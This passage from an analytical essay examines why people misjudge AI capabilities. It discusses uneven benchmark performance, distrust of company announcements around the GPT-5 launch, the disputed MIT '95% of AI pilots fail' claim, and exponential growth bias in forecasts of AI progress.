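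Skilled people working in their own field often failed to notice that they had given GPT-4 a problem it couldn't reliably solve. But the brand problem was the only one of its kind in the experiment, and the researchers designed it so that GPT-4 would fail without careful guidance, so the result doesn't show how often AI misleads consultants in their ordinary work.

### Expert science and misread clocks

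Models newer than GPT-4 also perform unevenly. Stanford HAI reports in its 2026 *AI Index* that the best models correctly answered 93% of the questions on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, while human experts scored 81.2%. On ClockBench, which has 720 questions about pictures of analog clocks, the best model read only about half of them correctly.

Clock reading has improved quickly since then. The figures for September in both years come from Illingworth (2026), in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*:

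| Date | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 13.3% | 89.1% |
| March 2026 | 50.6% | 90.1% |
| September 2026 | 66.7% | 90.7% |

The latest of these scores is from GPT-5.6 Sol, a very capable model that still misread a third of the clocks this autumn. GPT-6 Astra is newer and may do better.

The early mistakes were also large. At the benchmark's launch, people who misread a clock were typically off by three minutes and the best model by an hour, according to The Decoder. The weakest models were off by about three hours, which is the average error of a random guess on a 12-hour dial.

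One cause seems to be how models combine visual clues. Stanford HAI describes a study by Fu and colleagues in which models trained on 5,000 artificial clock pictures improved on familiar designs but not on distorted dials or thinner hands. When a model confused the hour and minute hands, it also became worse at judging their direction.

Models that generate pictures have a related weakness. Watches in advertisements nearly always show 10:10, and *It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026) tested whether image models could draw other times. Cazzaniga asked for three clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. The 20 current models tested got all three right in 34% of their pictures, or in 75% when he also supplied a drawing of the correct dial. Drawing a clock is a different skill from reading one, but a child who can tell the time would find the models' mistakes in either task baffling.

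Illingworth thinks clock reading improved because somebody made it a benchmark. Every clock face has a right answer, and anyone can produce as many labelled examples as they like. If he is right, we can infer little from the improvement about easy tasks that nobody has thought to measure, and models may still fail at many of them.

### Why one failure misleads

Someone who sees a model fail to read a clock, which most children can do, may conclude that its physics must be poor too, whatever its test scores. They may reason that a person who can't read a clock can't do advanced physics either.

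The second step is true of people. Psychologists have long found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. People also learn things in roughly the same order. For example, they learn to read a clock many years before they learn quantum mechanics.

The conclusion depends heavily on that step. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of physicists and 10% of other adults misread a certain clock. A misreading then lowers the odds that a person is a physicist by 90%. Now suppose that 80% of models with expert-level physics and 95% of weaker models misread the clock. The same mistake then lowers the odds that a model has expert-level physics by only about 16%.

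AI performance can vary widely between tasks. OpenAI's o3 scored higher than experts on GPQA Diamond in late 2024, but about nine months later the best model on ClockBench still misread 87% of the clocks.

An AI model that beats another on one benchmark usually beats it on most others. The ECI can summarise many benchmarks in one number only because of this pattern. But the pattern only helps to compare models with one another. It doesn't mean that the tasks people find easy are also the easy ones for AI, which the inference from clocks to physics requires.

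### Two observers of the same model

Suppose a model succeeds at 95% of short programming tasks and 40% of tasks that involve reading diagrams. One observer tests it on ten of the programming tasks, and another on ten of the diagram tasks.

| | Programming | Diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| Expected successes in ten | 9.5 | 4 |
| Chance of nine or ten successes | 91% | 0.2% |
| Chance of five or fewer successes | less than 0.01% | 83% |

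The programmer will almost certainly conclude that the model is excellent, and the other observer will probably conclude that it is unreliable. Both are right about the tasks they tried, but they are mistaken if they treat their ten tasks as representative of everything the model can do.

More testing of the same kind would make both observers more certain without bringing them closer to agreement. After 100 tasks each, the programmer would have seen about 95 successes and the other observer about 40. They could resolve the disagreement by trying each other's tasks, or by agreeing on which mixture of tasks they care about. For work that is half programming and half diagrams, the model's success rate is 67.5%, which neither would have guessed from their own tests.

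Uneven performance can also distort beliefs about the rate of progress. If the next model gets 70% of the diagrams right but is no better at programming, the programmer will say that AI has stalled, while the other observer will say that it has improved greatly.

### How people generalise from a model's answers

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan measured such inferences directly. Participants in an online survey estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 responses, using questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and logic.

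For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. A correct answer about a television comedy, for example, has no obvious bearing on arithmetic. The researchers therefore concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds, and trained a small language model to predict which pairs would.

That model predicted a 46% chance that people would revise their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. It also predicted that a wrong answer to a simple question about colours would probably change what people expected in chemistry, while a correct answer would have little effect.

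People can reasonably react more to a model's errors than to its correct answers. If they already expect it to get an easy question right, they learn something new only when it gets the question wrong. They go wrong when they assume that questions that are easy for humans are also easy for the model.

Vafa and colleagues also compared the predicted expectations with how eight models of the time actually performed. For each question they calculated

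*y b* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

where *b* is the probability that people give to a correct answer, *y* is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and α sets how heavily the model's wrong answers count. They then scaled the average to lie between 0 and 1. With α at 1, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight. With α at 99, which suits a user who would rely on a model only when at least 99% sure of it, GPT-4 had the worst.

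The researchers conclude that larger models can create false confidence, but the ranking of GPT-4 and Alpaca, a far weaker model, rests on a tiny difference. In the strictest case, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and Alpaca scored 0.392. Because α is so high in that case, the scores depend almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong. They therefore mean that people would have given GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of being right on the questions it failed, and Alpaca 61%. That is a large degree of overconfidence, and people were overconfident about all eight models.

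A better model can even give worse results if people misjudge where it works. In the paper's example, one model can do only arithmetic. A second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who recognises the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic questions, and every answer is right. A user who sees the second model do multivariable calculus may trust it with all three subjects. If each makes up a third of the questions, a third of the answers will be wrong.

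### Losing confidence in an algorithm

People can also judge a machine too harshly on a task they have watched it do. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants. The task was to predict how well business students had done on their course in three studies, and to rank US states by their number of airline passengers in the other two. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on a person's forecasts, usually their own, or on a statistical model's.

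The model was more accurate than people in every study. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in predictions about students and 90% to 97% larger in predictions about airline passengers. Before choosing, some participants saw results from the model, some from the person, some from both and some from neither.

Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. In the first study, people who had seen no results rated their confidence in the model at 3.0 out of 5, while those who had seen only the model's results rated it at 2.5. Seeing human errors had little effect on confidence in human forecasts. Of the participants who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it.

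These participants had less excuse than someone puzzled by a model misreading a clock. They had just watched the model do the same task, so they didn't have to guess how it would do on an unfamiliar one, and their bonus depended only on accuracy.

Later experiments found limits to the effect. In *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, it disappeared as the errors participants saw the AI make got smaller. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly. People can nearly always edit what a chatbot writes, so they may be more forgiving of it than the 2015 studies suggest. But unlike a forecasting formula, a chatbot does thousands of kinds of task, so its users have many more chances to see it fail.

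### Crediting models with skills they lack

Uneven performance misleads admirers of AI as well as sceptics. In people, clear and confident writing is some evidence of clear thinking, since both take effort and education, but AI can write this way without thinking clearly.

In the consultants' experiment, graders who didn't know the right answer to the brand problem scored each recommendation for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those without AI averaged 5.3 out of 10, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues estimate that AI added between 1.4 and 1.8 points. That puts the wrong answers written with AI at about 7, a point above the average for correct answers written without it. A manager who judged the advice by how well it read would often have preferred the wrong recommendation.

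Spectacular results, like fluent writing, can lead people to overestimate what else AI can do. A person who can prove a famous theorem can presumably also fill in a form or fold a shirt, but the same inference is unreliable for AI. Stanford HAI reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, even though they reach 89.4% on a benchmark of simulated ones. People wrongly judge one ability by another when they expect robot housekeepers soon because AI has helped to solve long-standing problems in mathematics, or when they doubt those results because AI misreads clocks.

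Even a single benchmark score can lead people to overestimate how broad a model's skill is. OpenAI announced a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that the organisation that runs the benchmark recorded that score with one setup, called a provider adapter, but only 62.7% with its standard setup. A reader who knows only the higher score may think the model can work out almost any unfamiliar game under any conditions.

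Because the errors run in both directions, they may partly cancel out across a population. That would fit Anthropic's finding that the public and the company's staff gave similar answers about what AI can do today. Uneven performance therefore better explains why individuals disagree than why the public as a whole expects slower progress than insiders do.

### When it is reasonable to dwell on failures

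Reliability is part of what people mean by capability, so giving heavy weight to failures is not always the mistake this section has so far treated it as. For example, few people would call a surgeon capable if they operated brilliantly on most days but badly on the rest.

Uneven performance is especially damaging in jobs with many steps. Suppose a job has ten steps, and a model succeeds at nine of them 99% of the time and at the tenth 40% of the time. Its average success rate per step is 93%, but it completes the whole job only 37% of the time. An employer who says the model can't do this job is right, even though it is nearly perfect at nine of the steps. If a person takes over the weak step and always gets it right, the success rate for the whole job rises to 91%. The model is then very useful, but only if the employer knows which step to give to a person.

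A model can also be inconsistent on a single task. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests models three times on each of 161 questions about scientific images, and a model gets credit for a question only if all three answers are right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score in November, 64%. Models differed much more in how consistently they answered questions than in how many they could answer at least once.

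Counting a question as solved if a model gets it right at least once, rather than every time, can affect the score more than the choice of model. A model with an 80% chance of success on every attempt will get a question right at least once in three tries 99% of the time, but all three times only 51% of the time. The 99% figure is close to what someone will experience if they can check the answers and try again, while the 51% figure matters far more to someone who has to act on each answer without checking it.

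How much weight failures deserve therefore depends on how much harm a mistake does, whether anyone will catch it, and how often the alternative fails. The participants in the 2015 studies had no such justification, since a mistake had the same consequences regardless of its source and people made larger ones. A hospital may reasonably refuse to use a model because of rare but dangerous errors, provided it has compared them with the errors of its staff.

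AI models' current failures may not be permanent. In September 2025, people were right not to trust any AI model to read a clock. Over the following year, the best model's error rate on this task fell from 87% to 33%. No one could have predicted from the original failures alone how long that improvement would take.

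## Hype, disappointment and distrust of those who report progress

People who can't test a new AI model on hard tasks must rely on what others report about it. AI companies know the most about their models, but they also profit the most from good news. Distrust of them may therefore lead people to underrate AI. For example, if a company announces a great advance and its product then fails in an obvious way, people may discount the next announcement even if it is true.

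Something like this happened after GPT-5 launched in August 2025. The evidence that distrust lowers the wider public's opinion of AI's abilities is much weaker, because many Americans who don't trust AI companies still think AI is very capable.

### How much an announcement is worth

A report is evidence for a claim only if the source would be less likely to make it when the claim is false. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

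odds after the report = odds before × *P*(report if true) / *P*(report if false)

In an invented example, a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is a major advance. The company would announce a major advance 95% of the time if the model were one, and 90% of the time if it weren't, so its announcement should raise the listener's estimate only to 31%. An outside tester would report a major advance 80% of the time if the model were one, and 10% of the time if it weren't, so the tester's report alone should raise the estimate from 30% to 77%.

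The listener is right to give the company's announcement almost no weight, but would be wrong to treat it as a sign that the model is bad. That would make sense only if the company boasted more often about weak models than about strong ones. People who ignore announcements and don't follow independent tests keep whatever opinion they formed earlier, which soon becomes an underestimate when AI is improving quickly.

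A tester's independence matters as much as its skill. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account of its tests on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a successor to GPT-5. A good result is weaker evidence if the company could have blocked a poor one.

The same company can also have different incentives in different documents. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 and the new era of work* (2025) called GPT-5 the company's "smartest, fastest, most useful model yet". In the model's safety system card, OpenAI reported only "modest improvement" on tests of whether GPT-5 could help to automate AI research. A high enough score on those tests could have obliged the company to add safeguards, so it may have had an incentive to report modest results.

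### What OpenAI promised and what users saw

People had been waiting for a successor to GPT-4 since March 2023. When GPT-5 launched on August 7, 2025, Sam Altman called it "a significant step along our path to AGI" (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI unveils GPT-5, a new flagship AI model*, 2025) and compared using it to talking to a "PhD-level expert" (ITPro, *OpenAI thought it hit a home run with GPT-5*).

GPT-5's launch went badly. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* lists misleading performance graphs, limits on use, and a fault in the switcher that chose which model version answered each question. OpenAI also removed older models from ChatGPT without notice. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, a Reddit post calling this "the biggest bait-and-switch in AI history" received 10,000 upvotes. The user who posted it wrote that the older GPT-4o had helped them through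 anxiety and depression. By August 12, OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for all paying users (Willison, 2025).

GPT-5 was also widely mocked for getting many labels wrong when users asked it to draw and label a map of North America. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT users revolt over GPT-5 release* reproduces a post that set the map beside Altman's promise of a PhD-level expert. Michael Rovatsos, a professor of AI at the University of Edinburgh, pointed to the map in an article suggesting that AI had perhaps "just plateaued". In the version published by the University of Edinburgh, he speculated that the new reasoning model might only be a way of querying existing models repeatedly and making them work harder.

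These complaints differ greatly as evidence about AI progress. People who missed GPT-4o's warmth had lost something they valued, but that doesn't show how well GPT-5 reasons. The faulty switcher could make GPT-5 look less capable than it was by sending hard questions to its weaker version. The map was a real failure, but AI performance is so uneven that one bad drawing is a poor guide to a model's other abilities.

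GPT-5's improvements were harder to see than the funny map. It had the best score on SWE-bench Verified and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61*. OpenAI found that GPT-5 made false statements in 1.6% of difficult conversations about health, compared with 12.9% for o3, which is a large gain for anyone who asks a chatbot about symptoms.

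Five days after GPT-5 launched, Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, described it in The New Yorker's *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* (2025) as the latest product to suggest that progress on large language models had stalled. In a passage quoted by onfocus (2025), he wrote that the views of critics like Gary Marcus "seem increasingly moderate".

### What METR measured at the time

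METR estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to *tdko's shortform*, a forum thread that follows METR's results, the previous best was 1 hour and 50 minutes, for xAI's Grok 4, and o3 had scored 1 hour and 32 minutes.

The horizon had therefore grown by half in the about four months since o3, which means a doubling about every six or seven months. METR called the result consistent with the long-term trend. In its progress report for that summer, METR (2025) wrote that AI's ability to work autonomously may even have been advancing faster than the trend. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 ran from 65 minutes to four and a half hours, so this measurement alone couldn't prove that GPT-5 was better than Grok 4, but it also didn't support the idea that progress had stalled.

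GPT-5 probably seemed disappointing partly because its name suggested one enormous step from GPT-4, when OpenAI had already delivered much of the improvement in models such as o3. By METR's later estimates, GPT-4's time horizon was about three and a half minutes and GPT-5's about three and a half hours, a sixtyfold increase. Free users could have seen a large improvement, since few of them had used the reasoning models released in between, but subscribers who already used o3 would have noticed much less.

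The sceptics' reading still looked possible for a few months, because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, only 25 minutes longer than GPT-5's. Then Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours in November 2025, and later models had longer horizons. GPT-6 Astra's is between 11 and 18 times GPT-5's, depending on which METR estimate for GPT-5 is used.

Specialists also drew conclusions from the launch. A reader of Redwood Research's AI safety blog asked whether a writer there was reading too much into a single model, and suggested that OpenAI may have been trying to build a cheap model instead of the most impressive one it could. Individual releases do vary. In February, tdko pointed out that Opus 4.6 had nearly tripled its predecessor's horizon just before GPT-5.3 scored lower than GPT-5.2.

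Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could work on software continuously for 30 hours, and METR then measured its time horizon at 1 hour and 53 minutes. A commenter in the same thread wrote that the result "decreases my trust in Anthropic's PR machine", which was "already pretty low". The commenter knew that the two figures measure different things, but it was reasonable to ask what 30 hours of work meant if the model couldn't reliably do a two-hour task. Anyone who ignored Anthropic's next announcements because of such distrust would have missed Opus 4.5, whose time horizon was more than twice as long as Sonnet 4.5's.

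### The claim that 95% of AI pilots failed

Eleven days after GPT-5's launch, Fortune reported that nearly all corporate trials of generative AI were failing (Estrada, 2025). The article was based on a report from Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The next day, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by 3.5% and shares in the software company Palantir fell by nearly 10%. Nolan (2025) linked the falls to both the MIT claim and Altman's warning of an AI bubble, so it is unclear how much of the loss the claim caused.

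Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Divide*, drew on interviews with 52 organisations, 153 survey responses collected at four industry conferences, and a review of more than 300 public AI projects. They estimated how many organisations had reached each stage with two kinds of AI tool:

| | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% |
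| Specialised business tools | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The 95% is every organisation outside the 5% in the bottom row, including the 40% that never looked at a specialised tool and another 40% that looked at one but didn't try it. Among organisations that ran a pilot, the failure rate was 75%, compared with 20% for general-purpose chatbots.

The sample was also small. If the percentages refer to the 52 organisations, about three had succeeded with a specialised tool, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 16%. Challapally and colleagues call their figures "directionally accurate", and warn that organisations willing to discuss AI may differ from those that refused.

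The paper also defines success in two ways. Under its chart, success means a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit that users or executives had noticed. In the appendix, it means use beyond the pilot stage with measurable targets. Neither definition supports the opening claim that 95% of organisations got "zero return". 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that researches careers and AI risk, points out that a project that broke even, or was on course to make a profit the following year, would count as a failure. It adds that the pilots used AI models from 2024.

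The method supports a much narrower conclusion, that by mid-2025 most organisations in a small, unrepresentative sample had not seen a large gain from specialised AI tools. Challapally and colleagues also found that employees at more than 90% of the companies used personal AI tools for work. A headline about that finding would have given a very different impression.

In *The MIT '95% of AI Pilots Fail' Statistic Doesn't Hold Up*, Zava (2026) reports that Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, read the study by Challapally and colleagues repeatedly but couldn't find how they had derived the 95%. He asked them to publish their data or retract the claim. Zava blames headline writers for merging two separate findings, but Challapally and colleagues themselves wrote of a "95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions".

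The source of the claim also had a stake in it. Project NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents, and the study recommends such systems as the remedy for failed pilots. People who would have questioned a company's claims of success apparently repeated this negative figure without asking who benefited from it.

Critics of the study also made mistakes. The study's industry scores measure disruption, such as changes in market share and the growth of new AI firms, so an industry can score zero even if many of its companies save money with AI. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) took the zero for energy and materials to mean that no company in the industry had gained anything, and objected to the score on that basis.

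In October, a Wharton survey found that about 75% of companies were already seeing positive returns from generative AI. *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* (Romero, 2025) describes how people shared this result and a contrasting one as if each settled the matter. Both could be roughly right, because a company can make a small profit from AI without a marked and sustained effect on its results. But someone who saw only one of the headlines would have been badly misled.

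These examples show that news coverage can mislead in either direction within a few months, but not whether coverage in general makes AI look better or worse than it is. To find that out, researchers would have to compare a large sample of stories with the evidence behind each one.

### Whether distrust lowers estimates of ability

Americans trust AI companies less than any other institution Anthropic asked about in its survey of nearly 52,000 people:

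| Trusted to decide how AI is developed and used | Share of Americans |
|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% |
| Federal government | 20% |
| International bodies | 20% |
| State and local government | 19% |
| AI companies | 15% |

The question was about who should make decisions rather than whose reports to believe, so the figures are only indirect evidence of how people react to announcements. Someone might accept a company's test results but still not want it to decide how AI is used.

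In the same survey, 75% of people thought AI was at least as good as humans at research, while only 15% said they trusted AI companies. Even if everyone who trusted the companies gave that answer, the other 60 percentage points would have to come from the 85% who didn't say they trusted them. So at least about 71% of that group thought AI was at least as good as humans at research.

For service and support, where people rated AI lowest, the same calculation gives at least 34%. Distrust may lower these ratings somewhat, which can't be checked because Anthropic hasn't published each group's answers separately. But it doesn't stop most people from thinking AI is good at research.

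Distrust seems more closely linked to whether people want AI in their lives. Nearly half of Americans wanted no AI in their own work, even on the tasks they rated it best at. People who used AI daily at work and at home trusted every institution more, including AI companies, but supported government involvement about as much as everyone else.

In a June 2026 Pew Research Center poll, 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image So Badly*, concludes that people trust AI less as they see more of it, but the Pew question didn't measure trust. In the same poll, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next two decades, up from 64% in 2024. People who thought AI was mostly hype would have little reason to expect job losses.

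Distrust may matter more for beliefs about the future than about the present, because people can try a chatbot today but largely have to rely on someone else's word for what AI will do in 2030. This could help explain why the public and Anthropic's staff agreed about current AI but disagreed so much about 2030. Company leaders have also missed several well-known deadlines, which gives people a reason to doubt new ones.

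Nobody has yet shown that distrust of AI companies causes the public's low expectations of AI. Researchers could test this by showing people the same test result, telling half that it came from an AI company and half that it came from a university, and asking both groups what they expect AI to do by 2030. If the two groups gave the same forecasts, distrust of companies would be a poor explanation.

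### What sceptics got right and wrong

Sceptics were right to doubt company leaders' boldest deadlines, such as Elon Musk's for the end of 2025, and to deny that GPT-5 was like a human expert in every subject. tdko noted that GPT-5's 80% time horizon was only 25 minutes, up from 20, while the fastest curve in *AI 2027* required four hours by the end of the year. This was a good reason to doubt that curve, and progress in 2025 was indeed slower than in the scenario.

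Newport's criticism of GPT-5 was partly right too. He told the radio network NPR that it was "a great piece of technology" but not the transformative one people had been promised since GPT-4, as Georgetown University's *Professor Cal Newport Featured on NPR's All Things Considered* reports. That was a fair judgement of GPT-5, but his suggestion that AI might not get much better proved wrong within months.

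Marcus was wrong to dismiss Eric Schmidt's forecast of rapid progress in mathematics. Marcus's reputation rose in August 2025 after GPT-5 disappointed people, but the launch had little bearing on whether Schmidt was right. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem 13 months later.

Less prominent sceptics made forecasts that were easier to test. The commenter who distrusted Anthropic's publicity had predicted that time horizons would fall behind even the older, slower trend before reaching 8 to 16 hours. Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, and did so earlier than that trend projected. The commenter had at least given a specific range to test the forecast against, and had admitted that it might be proved wrong "very soon".

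People who distrust AI companies can also distrust others who merely agree with them. Todd writes that when he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, many readers accused him of believing company leaders' hype. His article's estimates of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 were mostly accurate or too low. The readers had judged his argument by whose views it resembled instead of checking the evidence.

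### Moving the goalposts

Some people stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Chess is the standard example. Many people considered it a test of intelligence until 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Afterwards it was easy to dismiss the victory as mere calculation.

Changing a test in this way can be reasonable. Deep Blue could only play chess, so its victory showed that chess was a worse test of general ability than people had thought. Similarly, a model that passes a medical exam may still be bad at practicing medicine.

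The change is less reasonable when someone says in advance that a result would convince them, then finds a new objection when it arrives. People often misremember their earlier views, so the best protection is to write down the test beforehand. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new mathematical ideas. When AI began to solve open problems, he could see that he had been wrong. Someone who had said only that AI lacks "real understanding" could keep that view whatever the models did.

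Supporters of AI can move the goalposts too, for instance by declaring that a vaguely worded prediction has come true.

People can also seem to disagree about AI's abilities when they only disagree about what counts as intelligence. One person may call a model intelligent and another may call it a calculating machine, yet both may expect it to prove the same theorems next year. If a survey's only question were whether AI is "really intelligent", their answers would wrongly suggest a perception gap.

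## Errors in extrapolating fast growth

Someone can know exactly how capable today's AI models are and still greatly underestimate next year's. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people underestimate compound growth, in which a quantity keeps multiplying by the same factor. This explains some of the forecasts of slow AI progress, but specialists also misread low benchmark scores and expected the speed-up since 2024 to fade.

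### Guessing the next number

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to project compound growth as if it were closer to linear. In experiments published in 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people the start of a growing series, as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to continue it by intuition. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, by Timmers and Wagenaar, reports that the answers fitted a simple rule. When a series multiplied by *e*^*b* at each step, people continued it as if it multiplied by α*e*^(β*b*), with α close to 1. Perfect extrapolation would make β equal to 1, but for most people β was about 0.20 with numbers and 0.04 with graphs.

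An index that rises through 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 over five years will reach 22,026 five years later if it keeps growing at the same rate. Someone who projects only 20% of the true exponential growth rate (β = 0.20) would guess about 400, and someone with a β of 0.04 would guess about 180. Wagenaar and Timmers found in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* that a longer series does not improve people's estimates.

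People extrapolate fast growth more accurately when the series is inverted so that it falls. When Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students falling series, the median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter of answers were about right. An AI trend can also be inverted, for example by counting the parts a 40-hour project has to be split into for a model to complete it. The project has to be split into 40 parts for a model with a one-hour time horizon, and into fewer parts each time the horizon doubles.

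### A correction that worked

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments with Americans in the second half of March 2020. In one, participants guessed the number of US cases on each of the past five days. Their average guesses rose in almost a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Participants underestimated the growth by 46%.

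In another experiment, all participants learned the current number of COVID-19 cases and that it was doubling every three days. Half then estimated the number 15 days ahead. The other half first made four intermediate estimates, three days apart, and their final estimates were 2.7 times as high. This second group also supported social distancing and a lockdown more strongly, although the evidence for that effect is weaker. Both groups had the same facts, so the difference came from working through the doublings. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* reports a similar effect in Germany.

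How a growth rate is expressed also affects how well people extrapolate it. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) told some people that cases were growing by 26% a day and others that they were doubling every three days, which is the same speed. When asked to project the number of cases, the first group gave a median guess of 15,000 and the second 256,000, while the correct answer was about a million. Answers were biased for 90% of the first group and 67% of the second. Publishing doubling times, as METR does, is therefore probably better than publishing monthly growth rates.

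Knowing about the bias isn't enough to avoid it. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, more than 80% of participants estimating case numbers thought others would guess too low, and then most of them guessed too low themselves.

### Forecasts slower than a straight line

LEAP's 80% time horizon forecasts from April and May 2026 make it possible to look for this bias in forecasts about AI. Beside the medians that the Forecasting Research Institute published, the table shows when each group's own forecast for 2026 would lead to eight hours, starting from April's 1.5 hours:

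| Group | Horizon at end of 2026 | Eight hours, if growth is linear | Eight hours, if doubling is steady | Date the group gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 2027 | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2028 | 2027 | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2029 | 2027 | 2037 |

Only the superforecasters' date fits linear growth. The experts and the public gave later dates than linear growth implies, so exponential growth bias can't be the whole explanation. They may have expected progress to run into obstacles, or METR to run out of hard enough tasks.

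### Why a score seems stuck and then jumps

Todd gives a different reason for his own slow forecasts. He hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%. The two rises are similar in log-odds, which are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a model that solves a share *p* of the tasks.

| Rise in score | Percentage points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
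| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |

The ECI uses an S-shaped curve on which a benchmark score's log-odds equal *a*(*C* − *D*). Log-odds therefore suit benchmarks, because each equal gain in capability *C* adds the same amount to them. If a model starts at 1% and its successors gain 1 unit of log-odds every six months, their scores will be 3%, 7%, 17%, 36%, 60%, 80% and 92%. The score rises by only six points in the first year and looks stuck. It then rises by 53 points in the next 18 months, although the models improve at the same pace throughout.

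Scores on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, and many people expected meaningful progress to take years more, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). But a score of 0% doesn't show how close a model is to its first success. If GPT-3's true success rate was one puzzle in a thousand, the rise to 5% was a gain of 4.0 in log-odds, and another gain of that size would bring the score to 73%. In December 2024, o3 scored at least 76%.

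Todd's forecast for FrontierMath is a good test of the method. He joined LEAP in August 2025, when the panel's question gave the top score as 19%. It had been about 2% when Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in November 2024. He predicted 32%, probably for the end of 2025. Here are two ways of extending the rise from 2% to 19%:

| | Same pace in percentage points | Same pace in log-odds | Actual score |
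|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 28% | 44% | 40.7% |
| September 2026 | 44% | 89% | 94% |

Todd's 32% is much closer to the line in percentage points than to the log-odds line, which did far better, though partly by luck. Scores jump when companies release new models, and dating the 19% a few months earlier would have made the log-odds forecast for 2025 much too high.

### Expecting a return to the old trend

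In early 2025, forecasters could see that AI had been improving faster since 2024, but they didn't know whether this would last. Todd writes that his forecasts were often halfway between the faster trend and the older one.

Choosing a doubling time halfway between a slow and a fast estimate can lead to a large error when growth compounds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour in February 2025. Over the next 20 months, the horizon would grow to 7 hours if it doubled every seven months, and to 47 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months. A doubling time halfway between those two gives 14 hours. METR's estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about 40 hours.

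Still, the forecast was reasonable at the time. The faster trend was based on a few models, and unusually fast growth often doesn't last. A forecaster who thinks the two trends equally likely can limit the worst possible error by choosing a number in between.

Low forecasts become harder to defend after several misses in the same direction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a 2021 contest in which the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt asked professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH and MMLU. Their predictions were too low, as were those in his follow-up contest for 2023. Todd says he corrected his own mistake by the end of 2025. In 2026 he forecast an 80% time horizon of six hours by the end of the year, well above LEAP's medians.

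### Old answers in new publications

Some expert forecasts seem slow because they are old. Researchers surveyed by ESPAI predicted that AI would solve a major open mathematics problem in about 2054, but their forecast was published 21 months after they gave it. If AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow nearly 60-fold in 21 months.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues conducted the previous survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in October 2023. A preprint followed within months, but the journal version came out two years after the survey. A reader of the journal version could easily have mistaken its survey responses, which predate the first reasoning models, for current opinions.

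Delay doesn't make the original forecasts less accurate, and it can't explain every late date. LEAP, for example, published its 2050 median for AGI within weeks of asking the question.

### How wording moves experts' answers

ESPAI asks when unaided machines will outperform people at every task and, separately, when every occupation will be fully automatable. Both questions are about feasibility, not adoption. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together, but the 2023 survey's forecasts were 2047 and 2116, a gap of 69 years. In the 2022 survey, the gap was 104 years.

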